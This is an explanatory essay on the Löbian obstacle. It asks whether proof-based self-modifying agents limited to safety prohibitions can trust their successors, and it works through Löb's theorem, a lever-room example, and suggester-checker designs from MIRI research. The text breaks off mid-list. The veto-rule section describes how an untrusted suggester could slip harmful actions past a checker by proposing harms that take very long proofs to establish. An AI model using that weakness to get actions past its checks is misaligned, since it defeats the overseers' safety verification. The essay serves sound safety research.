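# Does restricting a self-modifying agent to safety constraints avoid the Löbian obstacle?

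## Proof-based agents and the problem of trusting a successor

The Löbian obstacle is a logical difficulty for self-modifying agents, which are programs that can rewrite their own code or build other programs to act after them. It concerns *proof-based agents*, which take an action only after finding a formal proof of a specified statement about that action. Before such an agent builds a successor, it has to prove something about what the successor will do. If the successor also acts on proofs and uses the same axioms, the natural argument for trusting it assumes that whatever those axioms prove is true. The agent cannot prove this assumption because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

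Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the obstacle for agents that pursue a goal in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Many people expect the obstacle to disappear for an agent that only has to prove that its actions break no prohibition. Whether they are right depends on which step of the original argument fails, so this section starts with the goal-seeking agent.

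### An agent that acts only on proofs

The agent in the tiling paper works with a *theory*, written T: a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference. T contains at least Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, together with whatever the agent needs to describe its surroundings. The agent has a goal G. For an action *a*, it looks for a T-proof of the sentence "if I take *a*, then G comes about", and it takes *a* only if it finds one. This condition is the *goal rule*. More generally, an *action rule* is any condition that an action must meet before the agent takes it; Yudkowsky and Herreshoff write "criterion of action". (Their own rule also lets through an action that provably leaves things at a default outcome, meaning what happens if the agent does nothing.)

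Suppose G is the arrival of a parcel at a depot. The agent might prove that driving along the coast road gets the parcel there, and then drive. It might also consider writing a better route-planning program and handing the van over to it. The tiling paper treats this as one more action under the same rule, so the agent may build the new program only after proving that if it does so, the parcel arrives. The same rule applies when the agent rewrites its own code, with its next version as the successor. "Tiling" refers to the pattern that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff hoped to obtain, in which an agent approves a successor much like itself, with the same goal, and that successor can approve another in turn, like identical tiles across a floor.

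Older formal models of intelligent agents leave this question out. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, stands outside its environment and assumes that its future versions will choose well. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) instead model an agent that is part of the world and has to convince itself that its future versions behave in desirable ways. Each action in their model determines both the agent's outward behavior and the program it runs next. Keeping the same code is therefore also a choice of successor, and it needs the same kind of argument as a radical redesign.

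Fallenstein and Soares call it unrealistic to assume that a practical machine would decide everything by formal proof. They defend the assumption because logic, though poorly suited to reasoning about the physical world, is well suited to reasoning about source code, and a self-improving system would probably use it wherever it needed very high confidence in a property of its next version. They also expect many features of the analysis to have counterparts in frameworks without proofs. That expectation is less secure. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with the observation that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Armstrong did not show that such agents tile, but Demski and colleagues sketch results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility. The result below is therefore about agents that act on proofs,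 and how far it applies to other agents is a separate question.

### Provability, consistency, soundness and reflection

A proof in T is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by one of the rules. A computer can check such a list, and numbers can encode sentences and lists of sentences, so T can express "the number *p* encodes a T-proof of φ" as a claim of arithmetic. The formula □φ abbreviates "some number encodes a T-proof of φ", and the symbol □ is called the *provability box*.

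If φ is "the parcel arrives", then φ is about a parcel, while □φ is about whether a proof of φ exists in T. T ⊢ φ is the claim, made from outside T, that T proves φ.

T is *consistent* if it proves no contradiction. Because a contradiction implies everything, T is consistent as long as it does not prove "0 = 1". The sentence ¬□(0 = 1), usually abbreviated Con(T), expresses this in T's own language. T is *sound* if all its theorems are true. Soundness is stronger than consistency, since a consistent theory can have false theorems.

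*Reflection* is the step from "T proves φ" to "φ". People who accept T's axioms take this step without noticing it, because they believe that the axioms are true and that the rules preserve truth. A proof-based agent can't rely on this informal argument. It acts on sentences it can prove, so to use reflection on φ when planning, it needs T itself to prove □φ → φ.

Even if T can describe its own proofs, it may not be able to prove that their conclusions are true. Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem gives a reason for caution, because it shows that truth differs from provability in a fixed theory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts, a sentence that amounts to "I am not provable in PA" is indeed not provable in PA, and is therefore true.

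### Löb's theorem

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about the opposite kind of sentence, one that amounts to "I am provable". Does PA prove it? Löb's answer, three years later, was yes, and it came out of a more general result:

**If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.**

So T proves the reflection statement "if □φ, then φ" only when T already proves φ. Reflection then adds nothing, because φ alone implies that statement.

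The proof uses three facts about the provability box, now known as the Löb conditions:

- **C1.** If T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ. A proof is a finite object, and T can confirm by calculation that it is correct.
- **C2.** T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Given proofs of "if φ then ψ" and of φ, one can join them into a proof of ψ, and T proves that this works.
- **C3.** T ⊢ □φ → □□φ. This is C1 again, now as a theorem of T: if there is a proof of φ, there is also a proof that there is a proof of φ.

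It also uses Gödel's diagonal lemma, which supplies sentences that refer to themselves. For any φ there is a sentence L, the *Löb sentence*, such that T ⊢ L ↔ (□L → φ). L amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then φ".

Now assume that T ⊢ □φ → φ. The argument runs as follows.

1. T ⊢ L → (□L → φ). *This is the left-to-right half of the equivalence that defines L.*
2. T ⊢ □(L → (□L → φ)). *T has just proved line 1, so by C1 it proves that line 1 is provable.*
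3. T ⊢ □L → □(□L → φ). *C2 distributes the box over the first arrow: a proof of L would yield a proof of "if □L, then φ".*
4. T ⊢ □L → (□□L → □φ). *C2 distributes the box over the second arrow.*
5. T ⊢ □L → □□L. *This is C3 applied to L: a proof of L would yield a proof that L is provable.*
6. T ⊢ □L → □φ. *Line 5 supplies the extra condition □□L in line 4, so it drops out. A proof of L would yield a proof of φ.*
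7. T ⊢ □L → φ. *Here the assumption enters, for the only time. It turns "φ is provable" at the end of line 6 into "φ".*
8. T ⊢ L. *Line 7 is word for word what L is equivalent to, so the right-to-left half of the equivalence gives L itself.*
9. T ⊢ □L. *T has proved L, so by C1 it proves that L is provable.*
10. T ⊢ φ. *Lines 7 and 9 together give φ.*

The first six lines hold for every φ, true or false, and show only that φ is provable if L is. The problem comes from line 7, which uses reflection to replace a claim about proofs with a claim about the world. Once T contains that implication, it can use the Löb sentence to prove φ itself, without any evidence about φ.

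Löb's theorem casts no doubt on PA. All of PA's theorems about the natural numbers are true, as the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry notes when it states Löb's result. But for any given sentence S, PA can prove "if PA proves S, then S" only when it can prove S itself.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which φ is "0 = 1", and Arbital's *Löb's theorem* derives it this way. Reflection for "0 = 1" is the implication □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. Since T refutes "0 = 1", this implication is equivalent in T to ¬□(0 = 1), which is Con(T). If T proved Con(T), it would also prove this implication, and hence "0 = 1" by Löb's theorem. So a consistent T does not prove its own consistency.

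This result also shows that a theory can be consistent but unsound. One example is PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". The axiom is false, but the theory contains no contradiction, because a contradiction would amount to a proof in PA that PA is consistent, and no such proof exists. An agent that checked its successor's theory only for contradictions would find nothing wrong with this one.

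The argument applies beyond arithmetic, to any notion of proof or belief that satisfies the three conditions in a language with self-referential sentences. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief, including S4, S5 and KD45, become inconsistent when the language allows such sentences. The logics of knowledge include the principle "if the agent knows φ, then φ". This is reflection applied to knowledge, so by Löb's theorem every φ becomes provable. The paper also notes that most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy rest on one of these logics. Löb's theorem therefore still applies if a designer replaces formal proof with a standard logic of knowledge.

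### The parent's argument, and the step that fails

Suppose a parent agent works with T and wants to build a successor that also works with T and has the same goal G and goal rule. In the parcel example, the successor is a better driver and may find routes that the parent never would. Let φ(*b*) stand for the sentence "if the successor takes action *b*, then G comes about". Given a description of what happens once the successor exists, the parent would like to argue in T as follows.

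1. *For every action b, if the successor takes b, then □φ(b).* The parent gets this by reading the successor's code. The code sends a command to the van only after a proof has passed the check, so any command that goes out has a proof behind it.
2. *For every action b, if □φ(b), then φ(b).* What the successor has proved is true.
3. *For every action b, if the successor takes b, then G comes about.* This follows from the first two lines.

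Given a further premise covering the case where the successor finds no proof and takes no action, the parent could conclude that building the successor leads to G, which is the statement its action rule requires it to prove.

The parent can prove the first line without judging whether the successor's proofs are sound, because the line is a fact about a finite program, of the kind that people who verify software routinely prove. The second line is a reflection principle, so Löb's theorem applies: if T proves "□φ(*b*) → φ(*b*)" for an action *b*, then T already proves φ(*b*). The parent could therefore use line 2 only if it had already proved, for every action available to the successor, that the action leads to G if the successor takes it. One such action is driving the van into the harbour, so the parent would need a proof either that the parcel arrives even then or that the successor will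 not drive into the harbour. A parent with all those proofs would not need line 2. Ordinarily the parent lacks them, so it cannot use line 2 and can conclude no more than that the successor will act only on what it has proved.

Fallenstein and Soares reach the same point in a model with expected utility, a score for how good an action's results are on average. Their agent has an untrusted *suggester*, which proposes an action along with a proof, and a trusted *checker* (they say "verifier"), which examines the proof. The proof must show that the proposed action scores at least as well as a fallback action chosen in advance, such as doing nothing. If the proof fails the check, the agent takes the fallback.

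A programmer can justify this design with a short argument. If the agent takes the fallback, it does exactly as well as the fallback. Otherwise, T proves that the chosen action does at least as well, and since the theorems of T are true, it does. Fallenstein and Soares want the agent to justify a successor of the same design by the same argument. They add the premise that the successor's fallback is no worse than the parent's, and they show that T can then prove every step except the claim that its own theorems are true. The programmer asserts that claim from outside T, but the agent would have to prove it inside T.

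If T did contain the missing premise in their model, then by Löb's theorem T would prove that every possible action of the successor scores at least as well as the successor's fallback. The fallback would then be provably the worst policy, which no designer of a cautious agent wants.

Adding the premise to T as an extra axiom does not help. A theory can assert reflection for all of its own sentences, but the case of "0 = 1" then lets it prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including "if I drive into the harbour, the parcel arrives", so an agent that used it would satisfy its action rule whatever it did. A parent may prove reflection for a successor whose theory is strictly weaker than its own, but then each generation has to use a weaker theory than the one before.

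The failure occurs even when the successor is an exact copy of the parent, running the same code with the same axioms. Fallenstein and Soares stress that the agent cannot justify even obviously safe rewrites. The mathematician Nik Weaver describes the oddity in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013). Before a rewrite, the machine seeks assurance that its later reasoning will be correct, but it cannot establish this even for its current reasoning.

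An agent in this position errs on the side of caution by rejecting a successor that it ought to accept and continuing with what it can prove directly. Löb's theorem rules out the general argument for trusting a successor, which relies only on the successor's method and would therefore work for any successor that uses the method properly. Some other argument might still justify a particular successor.

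### Why the parent cannot check the proofs in advance

The parent does not need to trust the successor's proofs wholesale if it can check them itself. Suppose the successor has already found a proof that the coast road gets the parcel to the depot, and gives the parent the text. The parent checks it line by line. Since both agents use T, the parent now has its own proof of φ(coast road). It does not have to infer that the statement is true from the fact that a proof exists. This is the case that Löb's theorem allows, in which T already proves φ.

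But the parent must decide whether to build the successor before the successor has found any proofs. Those proofs will concern situations that have not arisen, and perhaps only the successor can find them. MIRI researchers call this constraint the *Vingean principle*, after the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announces a technical report by Fallenstein and Soares, explains that an agent that could predict in detail what its smarter successors will do would already be as smart as they are, so it has to reason about them more abstractly.

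Human engineers do this too. The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer, could not foresee its moves. The wiki article *Vingean reflection* describes how they formed a well-founded belief that it was trying to win by reasoning about how it searched through possible continuations of the game. In the tiling model, the principle means that the parent may refer to the successor's actions only inside quantifiers, as in "for every action *b* that the successor takes". It may not rely on sentences such as "the successor will take the coast road, and here is why that works". All three lines of the parent's argument above obey this rule. The rule also prevents the parent from escaping the harbour problem by predicting what the successor will do in each situation.

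The difference between checking proofs one at a time and vouching for them all at once is familiar in logic, and the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry gives a close example. For each particular number *n*, PA can prove that *n* does not encode a proof of a contradiction in PA, by decoding *n* and checking. PA cannot prove the single statement that this holds for every *n*, because that statement is Con(PA). Similarly, the parent could check any proof the successor will act on if it saw that proof, but no theorem of T covers all of them beforehand.

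The Löbian obstacle remains even when the agent has only finitely many possible observations and actions, as in Fallenstein and Soares's setup, so it does not come from an infinity of possible proofs. Suppose that the successor will have just two options, the coast road and the mountain road, and that the parent has no proof about either. The parent needs reflection for two sentences, "if the successor takes the coast road, G comes about" and the same sentence about the mountain road. By Löb's theorem, T can prove reflection for a sentence only if it can prove the sentence itself, and T has proved neither. The parent lacks these proofs because finding proofs of this kind is the work for which it wanted a successor.

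The parent could arrange to see every proof in time by not letting the successor act. Weaver considers this arrangement, in which the successor can think but serves only as a theorem-proving assistant. The parent reads each proof and takes the action itself. But the parent has to stay in charge for as long as there is anything to do, and the pair can act no faster than the parent can check proofs. An agent that replaces its own code with a new version cannot use the arrangement in this form, because the old version is no longer running to check the new version's proofs.

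## What a prohibition-only rule says, and why it seems to help

The parent's argument failed at the step from "the successor has proved that this action achieves the goal" to "this action achieves the goal". A natural response is that the parent was trying to prove too much. Perhaps it only needs to know that the successor will do no harm, not that it will succeed at anything.

To test this idea, suppose an agent stands in a room with ten levers. Lever 3 fills a water tank, which is the goal G. Lever 7 releases a poisonous gas, which is the forbidden outcome D (for "disaster"). The other eight levers do nothing. After one pull, all the levers lock, so the room ends up unchanged, with a full tank, or with gas. The theory T includes a wiring diagram of the room, so the effect of each lever follows from T's axioms, but the agent does not know these effects at the start. To learn what a lever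 does, it has to trace the wires and write up the result as a proof, and some wires are much longer than others. The agent may also leave the levers alone, which gives the default outcome ∅, or build a successor and let it choose a lever.

### Why a prohibition looks easier to satisfy

The sentence "if I pull this lever, the tank fills" is true of one lever, while "if I pull this lever, there is no gas" is true of nine. The second sentence is also never much harder to prove than the first. The room cannot end with both a full tank and gas, so one extra line turns any proof that a lever fills the tank into a proof that it releases no gas. But a proof that lever 2 releases no gas does not show that it fills the tank.

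Doing nothing also usually satisfies a prohibition. An agent that must fill the tank is stuck if it finds no proof, but an agent that only has to avoid gas can stand still. This fallback works only if the default outcome is harmless. If the gas were on a timer and would escape unless someone pulled lever 4, standing still would lead to D. The agent would then need a proof about lever 4, much as a goal-seeking agent needs one about lever 3.

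The fallback matters even more when the parent considers a successor. The plain goal rule requires the parent to show that the successor will find a lever that works, even though it cannot foresee how a better reasoner will search. With a prohibition, the parent can ignore the successor's competence, because a successor that finds nothing does nothing, and no gas escapes. The parent can therefore consider building a successor whose abilities it cannot estimate, if it can rule out one kind of behavior.

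Finally, people already prove safety properties of real programs. Kumar and Fallenstein's 2017 talk slides, *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, mention seL4, an operating-system kernel. An argument about seL4's architecture reduces its security to whether the code meets its specification, and a machine-checked proof can show that it does. A designer might hope to prove "the successor never releases the gas" in the same way.

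*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) makes the best recent case for this hope. ("Reflection" here means a program's ability to inspect and modify itself, not the step from provability to truth.) Amin argues that earlier attempts to reason about self-modifying systems failed because checking the systems' changes was not feasible, and that it now is. In her design, an untrusted proposer, which may be a person or a language model, submits a change with evidence, and a small trusted gate examines the evidence before the change takes effect.

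One of her examples is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, whose rule for applying functions can be changed. The gate requires a proof that the new rule is a conservative extension of the old one, which roughly means that whatever worked before still gives the same result. It allows a change that makes a number in the function position multiply the numbers after it, so that (2 3 4) evaluates to 24, while 1 + 2 is still 3. It blocks a change that would double every numerical result, because no such proof exists.

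This is real self-modification and a real constraint, and the gate can check a change without information about its purpose. But Löb's theorem never prevented this kind of checking, because the gate has the proof for each change before admitting it. The parent's difficulty is with proofs that its successor has not yet found. Amin leaves related questions open, including the proof theory of repeated reflection and which combinations of system and gate cannot work together at all.

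### Three rules that all pass for "only safety constraints"

People who suggest restricting an agent to safety constraints may mean any of three action rules. In each, *a* is an action available to the agent.

- (i) The *prohibition-only rule*: take *a* only after finding a T-proof of "if I take *a*, then not D". Building a successor counts as an action like any other.
- (ii) The *veto rule*: take *a* unless you have found a T-proof of "if I take *a*, then D". Again, building a successor counts as an action like any other.
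- (iii) The *inheritance rule*: follow the prohibition-only rule for actions that build no successor, and build a successor only after establishing that its program contains this same rule and the same checker.

If the agent can prove neither that pulling a lever is safe nor that it is unsafe, the prohibition-only rule forbids pulling it and the veto rule allows it. The inheritance rule differs from both because it requires the parent to establish a fact about the text of the successor's program, not about the consequences of the successor's actions.

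Suppose the agent has traced levers 1 to 5 and proved what each does, but has not started on levers 6 to 10. The table shows which levers it may pull under each rule, including the plain goal rule and the rule from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 tiling paper, which accepts either the goal or the default outcome.

| Action rule | Condition for pulling lever *n* | Levers the agent may pull |
|---|---|---|
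| Plain goal rule | a proof of "if I pull *n*, then G" | 3 |
| Tiling paper's rule | a proof of "if I pull *n*, then ∅ or G" | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Prohibition-only rule | a proof of "if I pull *n*, then not D" | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Veto rule | no proof of "if I pull *n*, then D" | all ten, including 7 |

The inheritance rule has no separate row because it applies to levers in the same way as the prohibition-only rule. For successors, the prohibition-only rule does meet the Löbian obstacle, because the parent again has to infer "harmless" from "proved harmless". The inheritance rule avoids that inference, but it relies on a checker that no later generation may replace with a better one.

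### Why the veto rule gives no guarantee

The veto rule also avoids the obstacle. A parent that follows it may build a successor unless it has found a proof that doing so leads to gas. The parent never has to prove that the successor is safe, so it never needs the premise that Löb's theorem would block, namely that the successor's proofs are true.

But the parent has also given up the conclusion that made the premise useful. If an agent acts under the veto rule, we can conclude only that it had found no proof of harm when it acted. In the table, the agent may pull lever 7 simply because it has not yet traced the wire.

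Searching longer does not solve this problem. If a lever releases gas, it does so after a finite number of steps, and because T describes the lever room completely, a calculation that follows the machinery up to that step is a proof of harm. A long enough search would therefore find the proof about lever 7. For a harmless lever no such proof exists (assuming that T is sound), so the search would go on forever. The agent has to stop at some point, and it then cannot tell a harmless lever from one with a long wire. It could try to prove that the lever is harmless, but an agent that waits for such a proof is following the prohibition-only rule. The problem is worse outside the lever room, where T's description of the world will have gaps and there may be no proof in either direction, however long the agent searches.

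This veto rule works especially badly for successors, because the parent can veto one only by proving that building it leads to gas. That usually means predicting that the successor will pull lever 7. By the Vingean principle, a parent can seldom predict the particular actions of a successor smarter than itself, so it is least likely to veto the successors it understands least. An untrusted suggester could exploit the same weakness by proposing actions whose harm takes a very long proof to establish. The prohibition-only rule prevents this, because the agent rejects any proposal without a proof of safety.

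The veto rule does have a guarantee in the opposite direction. If T is sound, every veto is correct, because an action that provably leads to D does lead to D. The rule also fails more safely if T is inconsistent. The Future of Life Institute's *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, a summary of the grant behind Kumar's project, notes that an inconsistent proof system could prove any action "safe". A prohibition-only agent with such a theory could therefore justify pulling lever 7. A veto agent with the same theory could prove that every action leads to D, and if it found those proofs in time, it would do nothing.

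Blocklists of malicious websites work like the veto rule. They are useful, but a site's absence from the list is only weak evidence that the site is safe. A designer who adopts safety constraints to get a proof of safety will not get one from the veto rule.

### The 2013 rule was already close to a prohibition

The agent in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's tiling paper can act without being certain of success. It takes an action *b* after proving "if I take *b*, then ∅ or G", and it expects the same of its successor. The agent also has to know that if its successor takes no action, the result is ∅. An agent that never acted would satisfy this rule without bringing about G.

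In the lever room, the tiling paper's rule and the prohibition-only rule allow the same levers and the same successors. The room can end in only three ways, so "the default outcome or the goal" and "no gas" are true in exactly the same cases, and T proves that they are equivalent. If the parent cannot justify a successor under the tiling paper's rule, calling the condition a safety constraint will not help it.

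Outside the room, the two rules can differ. Let F mean "neither the default outcome ∅ nor the goal G". Proving that an action leads to ∅ or G is the same as proving that it does not lead to F, so the tiling paper's 2013 rule is always a prohibition. It is a very broad one, since it forbids every change except the one the agent was built to make. If an eleventh lever rings a bell, the 2013 rule forbids pulling it, because ringing the bell is neither the default outcome nor the goal, while a rule against gas allows it. Most people who propose safety constraints want the narrower kind of rule, which forbids a short list of disasters and allows everything else. If such a rule avoids the Löbian obstacle, it must be because it forbids less, since the 2013 rule is also a prohibition.

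Conversely, a designer who cares only about avoiding D can use "not D" as the goal in the tiling paper's rule. As long as the default outcome does not include D, "∅ or not D" is equivalent to "not D", so the rule becomes the prohibition-only rule.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discuss a case of this kind, in which humans the agent does not trust suggest the proofs and the rule serves to exclude a disaster D. This use of a safety constraint is attractive because the humans may have any purposes they like, and the agent does not have to share them or even know them. Someone who wants the bell rung can supply a proof that ringing it releases no gas. But if T is sound, nobody who wants the gas released can supply a valid proof that lever 7 is harmless.

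The humans also can't do damage by withholding information. A valid proof remains valid whatever else one learns, so hiding information can at worst deprive the agent of a good action, in which case the agent does nothing. This protection depends on the rule's demand for proof, and a rule about averages would not provide it. Suppose an agent accepts any bet worth at least $20 on average, and someone offers a bet on a fair coin that pays $50 for heads and $10 for tails. The average is $30, so the agent accepts. If the person offering the bet has already seen the coin land tails, the agent has accepted a bet worth only $10, which its rule would have rejected had it known. A prohibition such as "the probability of D must stay below one in a million" has the same weakness.

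In the disaster case, the agent itself checks every proof that the humans suggest. It faces the Löbian obstacle only when the humans suggest building another agent to do the checking from then on.

### Always safe, otherwise free to change

Later work at MIRI stated the problem in terms of safety from the start. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, worked with HOL, or higher-order logic, the logic behind a family of programs that check mathematical proofs. One intended use was a system that can replace itself with a new version while always satisfying some safety property. The new version doesn't have to be better at anything, but it may improve in any way its designers or predecessors can devise, as long as the safety property holds throughout.

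Fallenstein and Kumar add that the system can replace even the part of its program that approves new versions, and they want it to remain safe when it does. The inheritance rule can't fully solve their problem, because it requires that part to stay the same.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, explained that few people had tried to model verification systems inside verification systems, and that theory alone might give a poor idea of where the engineering difficulties lie. The planned next step was a toy agent. In their slides two years later, Kumar and Fallenstein place it in Botworld, a simulated grid world in which robots can build, inspect, reprogram and destroy one another. The task is to build an agent that can turn itself into a provably safe agent of the same general design, where "safe" could mean, for example, that a certain robot survives. The agent has the suggester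 and checker described earlier, and the suggester must prove that its command is no worse than a default command.

"No worse than the default" differs slightly from "not D". In the version of the lever room where the gas is on a timer, the default is already a disaster, so an agent with the comparative rule might pull lever 7 because that makes nothing worse. The prohibition-only rule would forbid that.

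Kumar and Fallenstein also want the agent to be able to raise a minimum utility requirement over time, where utility is a score for how good an outcome is. Suppose the gas scores −100, no change scores 0, and a full tank scores 1. A minimum of 0 gives the prohibition-only rule, since the agent may pull any lever except lever 7. A minimum of 1 gives the plain goal rule, since only lever 3 will do. Both rules require the agent to prove a statement of the form "if I take this action, the score is at least *c*", and differ only in the value of *c*. A prohibition and a goal can thus be two settings of one requirement, so it would be surprising if the obstacle blocked all the settings people call goals but none of those they call constraints.

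Kumar made a similar point when interviewed for Creighton (2019), *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*. He said the technical problem is largely independent of what "safe" means, because much of it is getting an agent to do anything at all reliably, by a method that still works as the agent becomes more capable. Creighton defines a safe agent as one whose actions consistently lead to the desired outcomes, whatever those are. Filling the tank is a safety property under that definition. People in this field who write about proving a successor safe therefore don't always mean proving that it breaks no prohibition.

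The Botworld project also shows limits to the comparison with ordinary program verification. By 2017 Kumar and Fallenstein had a formal description of Botworld and part of a proof that the suggester and checker work correctly. They estimated that a self-improving agent would take about four more person-years, on top of the more than 25 that had gone into the tools it relied on. They also warned that proofs about AI systems in general were premature, because nobody had clear specifications to prove. This problem applies to prohibitions as much as to goals, since "the successor harms nobody" is harder to write down in T than "lever 7 releases gas".

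Even when the specification is clear, Kumar and Fallenstein find the same gap as in the parent's original argument, now between "the successor has proved that this action is safe" and "this action is safe".

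## Why Löb's theorem blocks trust in safety proofs too

Under the prohibition-only rule, a parent may build a successor only after proving that building it leads to no forbidden outcome. The obvious proof reuses the parcel argument, with "is safe" in place of "achieves the goal".

### The parent's argument, rewritten for safety

Safe(*b*) means "action *b* leads to no forbidden outcome". In the lever room, this means that if someone pulls lever *b* in the untouched room, no gas escapes. That is a fact about the machinery, true of nine levers and false of lever 7, whether or not anyone ever pulls them. Like its parent, the successor works with the theory T and follows the prohibition-only rule. The parent would like to argue in T as follows.

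1. *For every lever b, if the successor pulls b, then □Safe(b).* The successor's code moves a lever only after a proof has passed the check.
2. *For every lever b, if □Safe(b), then Safe(b).* What the successor has proved safe is safe.
3. *For every lever b, if the successor pulls b, then Safe(b).* This follows from lines 1 and 2.
4. *If the successor pulls no lever, no gas escapes.* An untouched room stays as it is.
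5. *If I build the successor, no gas escapes.* This follows from lines 3 and 4.

The prohibition helps with line 4, since a successor that does nothing is good enough. The parent establishes line 1 by reading the successor's program, as before. That leaves line 2, which is again a reflection principle. It covers only ten sentences, one for each lever, so it is narrower than trust in everything the successor might prove. But the parent needs all ten, because it does not know which lever the successor will choose.

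In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver describes this demand without mentioning goals. Agents may act once they have established that an action is licensed. Building another agent is harder than accepting its judgement that one particular action is licensed, because the builder must affirm in advance every such judgement the new agent might make. That requirement is equally hard to meet whether "licensed" means "useful" or "harmless".

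### No line of Löb's proof depends on the subject of φ

Löb's theorem applies to prohibitions as well as goals, because every step of its proof works whether φ is "the parcel arrives" or "no gas escapes".

The diagonal lemma gives a Löb sentence L for any φ that T can express. Lines 1 to 6 use only the definition of L and the conditions C1, C2 and C3, so they don't depend on what φ means. Line 7 adds the assumption □φ → φ, and the last three lines need only C1, the definition of L and elementary logic. Every step therefore remains correct when Safe(7) replaces φ, and the Löb sentence becomes "if this sentence is provable, then pulling lever 7 releases no gas".

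Modern statements of the theorem likewise put no condition on φ. In *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Rocq*, Bailitis, Kirst and Forster (2025) study the theorem using Rocq, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. They require both the formal system and its provability predicate, the formula that the box represents, to be strong enough. Demski and colleagues describe the agents in equally general terms, as having to prove that their actions "achieve some criteria".

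The conditions concern only the system and its box, so any exemption must come from there. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* seeks one for logics of knowledge and belief. It defines a logic as Löb-safe if each of its boxes either violates one of the conditions for Löb's theorem or leaves room for contradictory beliefs. The logic it proposes therefore omits a principle called overconfident belief, which says that if an agent believes φ, it also believes that it knows φ. Adding this principle would make Löb's theorem derivable again. A designer can adjust a notion of belief in this way, but not ordinary provability in T, which satisfies C1, C2 and C3. The proofs that a prohibition-only agent acts on are ordinary proofs in T.

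### What happens at lever 7

Suppose T proved the trust statement for lever 7, "if □Safe(7), then Safe(7)". By Löb's theorem, T would then prove Safe(7), so any agent using T could satisfy the prohibition-only rule and pull the gas lever, including the parent, which needed only some assurance about its successor. T can also prove from the wiring diagram that lever 7 releases gas, so T would be inconsistent.

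A shorter derivation shows what the parent is asking for. It uses the fact that T can refute Safe(7).

1. T ⊢ ¬Safe(7). *Following the wire from lever 7 leads to the gas valve.*
2. T ⊢ □¬Safe(7). *T has just proved line 1, so by C1 it proves that line 1 is provable.*
3. T ⊢ □Safe(7) → □(0 = 1). *A proof of Safe(7) would combine with the proof of its negation to give a contradiction.*
4. T ⊢ □(0 = 1) → □Safe(7). *A contradiction implies everything, including Safe(7).*
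5. T ⊢ ¬□Safe(7) ↔ Con(T). *Lines 3 and 4 make "Safe(7) is provable" equivalent to "a contradiction is provable", so their negations are equivalent too.*

Because T refutes Safe(7), the trust statement "if □Safe(7), then Safe(7)" is equivalent in T to ¬□Safe(7), and so to Con(T). The parent wants to know that its successor will never prove the gas lever harmless. Proving this in T would require proving that T is consistent, which a consistent T can't do, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

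The other nine levers cause no such trouble. The parent has already traced lever 2 and proved Safe(2), so "if □Safe(2), then Safe(2)" follows and adds nothing. Lever 6 is also harmless, though the parent has not traced its wire. T proves the trust statement for lever 6 too, but the parent can't use it as a shortcut, because Löb's proof turns any proof of that statement into a proof of Safe(6).

The parent can therefore approve a successor that can physically reach only levers 1 to 5. The parent has proved all five safe, so no gas escapes whatever the successor does, even if the successor's proofs are invalid. This successor might still be useful, for instance if it works out faster which of the five fills the tank. But the parent wanted a better reasoner partly to extend the list of permitted levers, and this successor can't do that.

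Tracing the remaining wires does not remove the obstacle. Suppose the parent traces all ten and learns that lever 7 is the only dangerous one. It may now pull any of the others itself. It still cannot approve a successor with access to lever 7 by this argument, because it would have to prove that the successor will never find a proof of Safe(7). The missing information is about T, and no amount of information about the levers supplies it. (This assumes that the successor may consider proofs of any length. With a fixed limit, T could in principle rule out a proof of Safe(7) by checking every text within the limit.)

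The parent can pull lever 2 without settling whether T is consistent, but it has to settle this before building a copy of itself. In the discussion of *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research*, one reader asks why people always state the obstacle for an agent judging its successor and not for an agent judging itself. The reply is that the subject is "criteria for action, not epistemology". The parent's rule allows it to pull lever 2 once it has proved Safe(2), a sentence about wires that does not mention T. To build the successor, the parent has to prove something about what another prover will do, which includes showing that T's proofs are reliable.

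### The same failure with a different safety condition

Fallenstein and Soares found the same gap in 2014 when they required an action to be at least as good as a fallback. They present this requirement as a safety measure because a fallback such as doing nothing is unlikely to destroy the world. Any benefit beyond that depends on how good the suggester is.

With the scores used earlier for the lever room (−100 for gas, 0 for no change, 1 for a full tank), a lever is at least as good as doing nothing exactly when it releases no gas, so their condition there is just Safe(*b*). In general the two differ, because their condition concerns expected utility, and a large enough gain can outweigh a small risk of disaster.

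The proof that a parent may build a successor of the same design has seven conditions. T is the parent's theory and T′ is the successor's.

- **(1)** T proves that the score for building the successor is an average over what may happen next. Usually the successor observes something and responds to it. With some probability the boundary between agent and environment breaks down, so that this description no longer applies, and the model assigns that case a fixed score.
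- **(2)** T proves that if the successor always took its own fallback, this average would be at least as high as the score of the parent's fallback.
- **(3)** T proves that, whatever the successor observes, the action it actually takes scores at least as well as its fallback. Together with (1) and (2), this gives the parent the theorem it needs.
- **(4)** For every predicate φ, T proves that for all numbers *n*, if T′ proves φ(*n*), then φ(*n*) is true.
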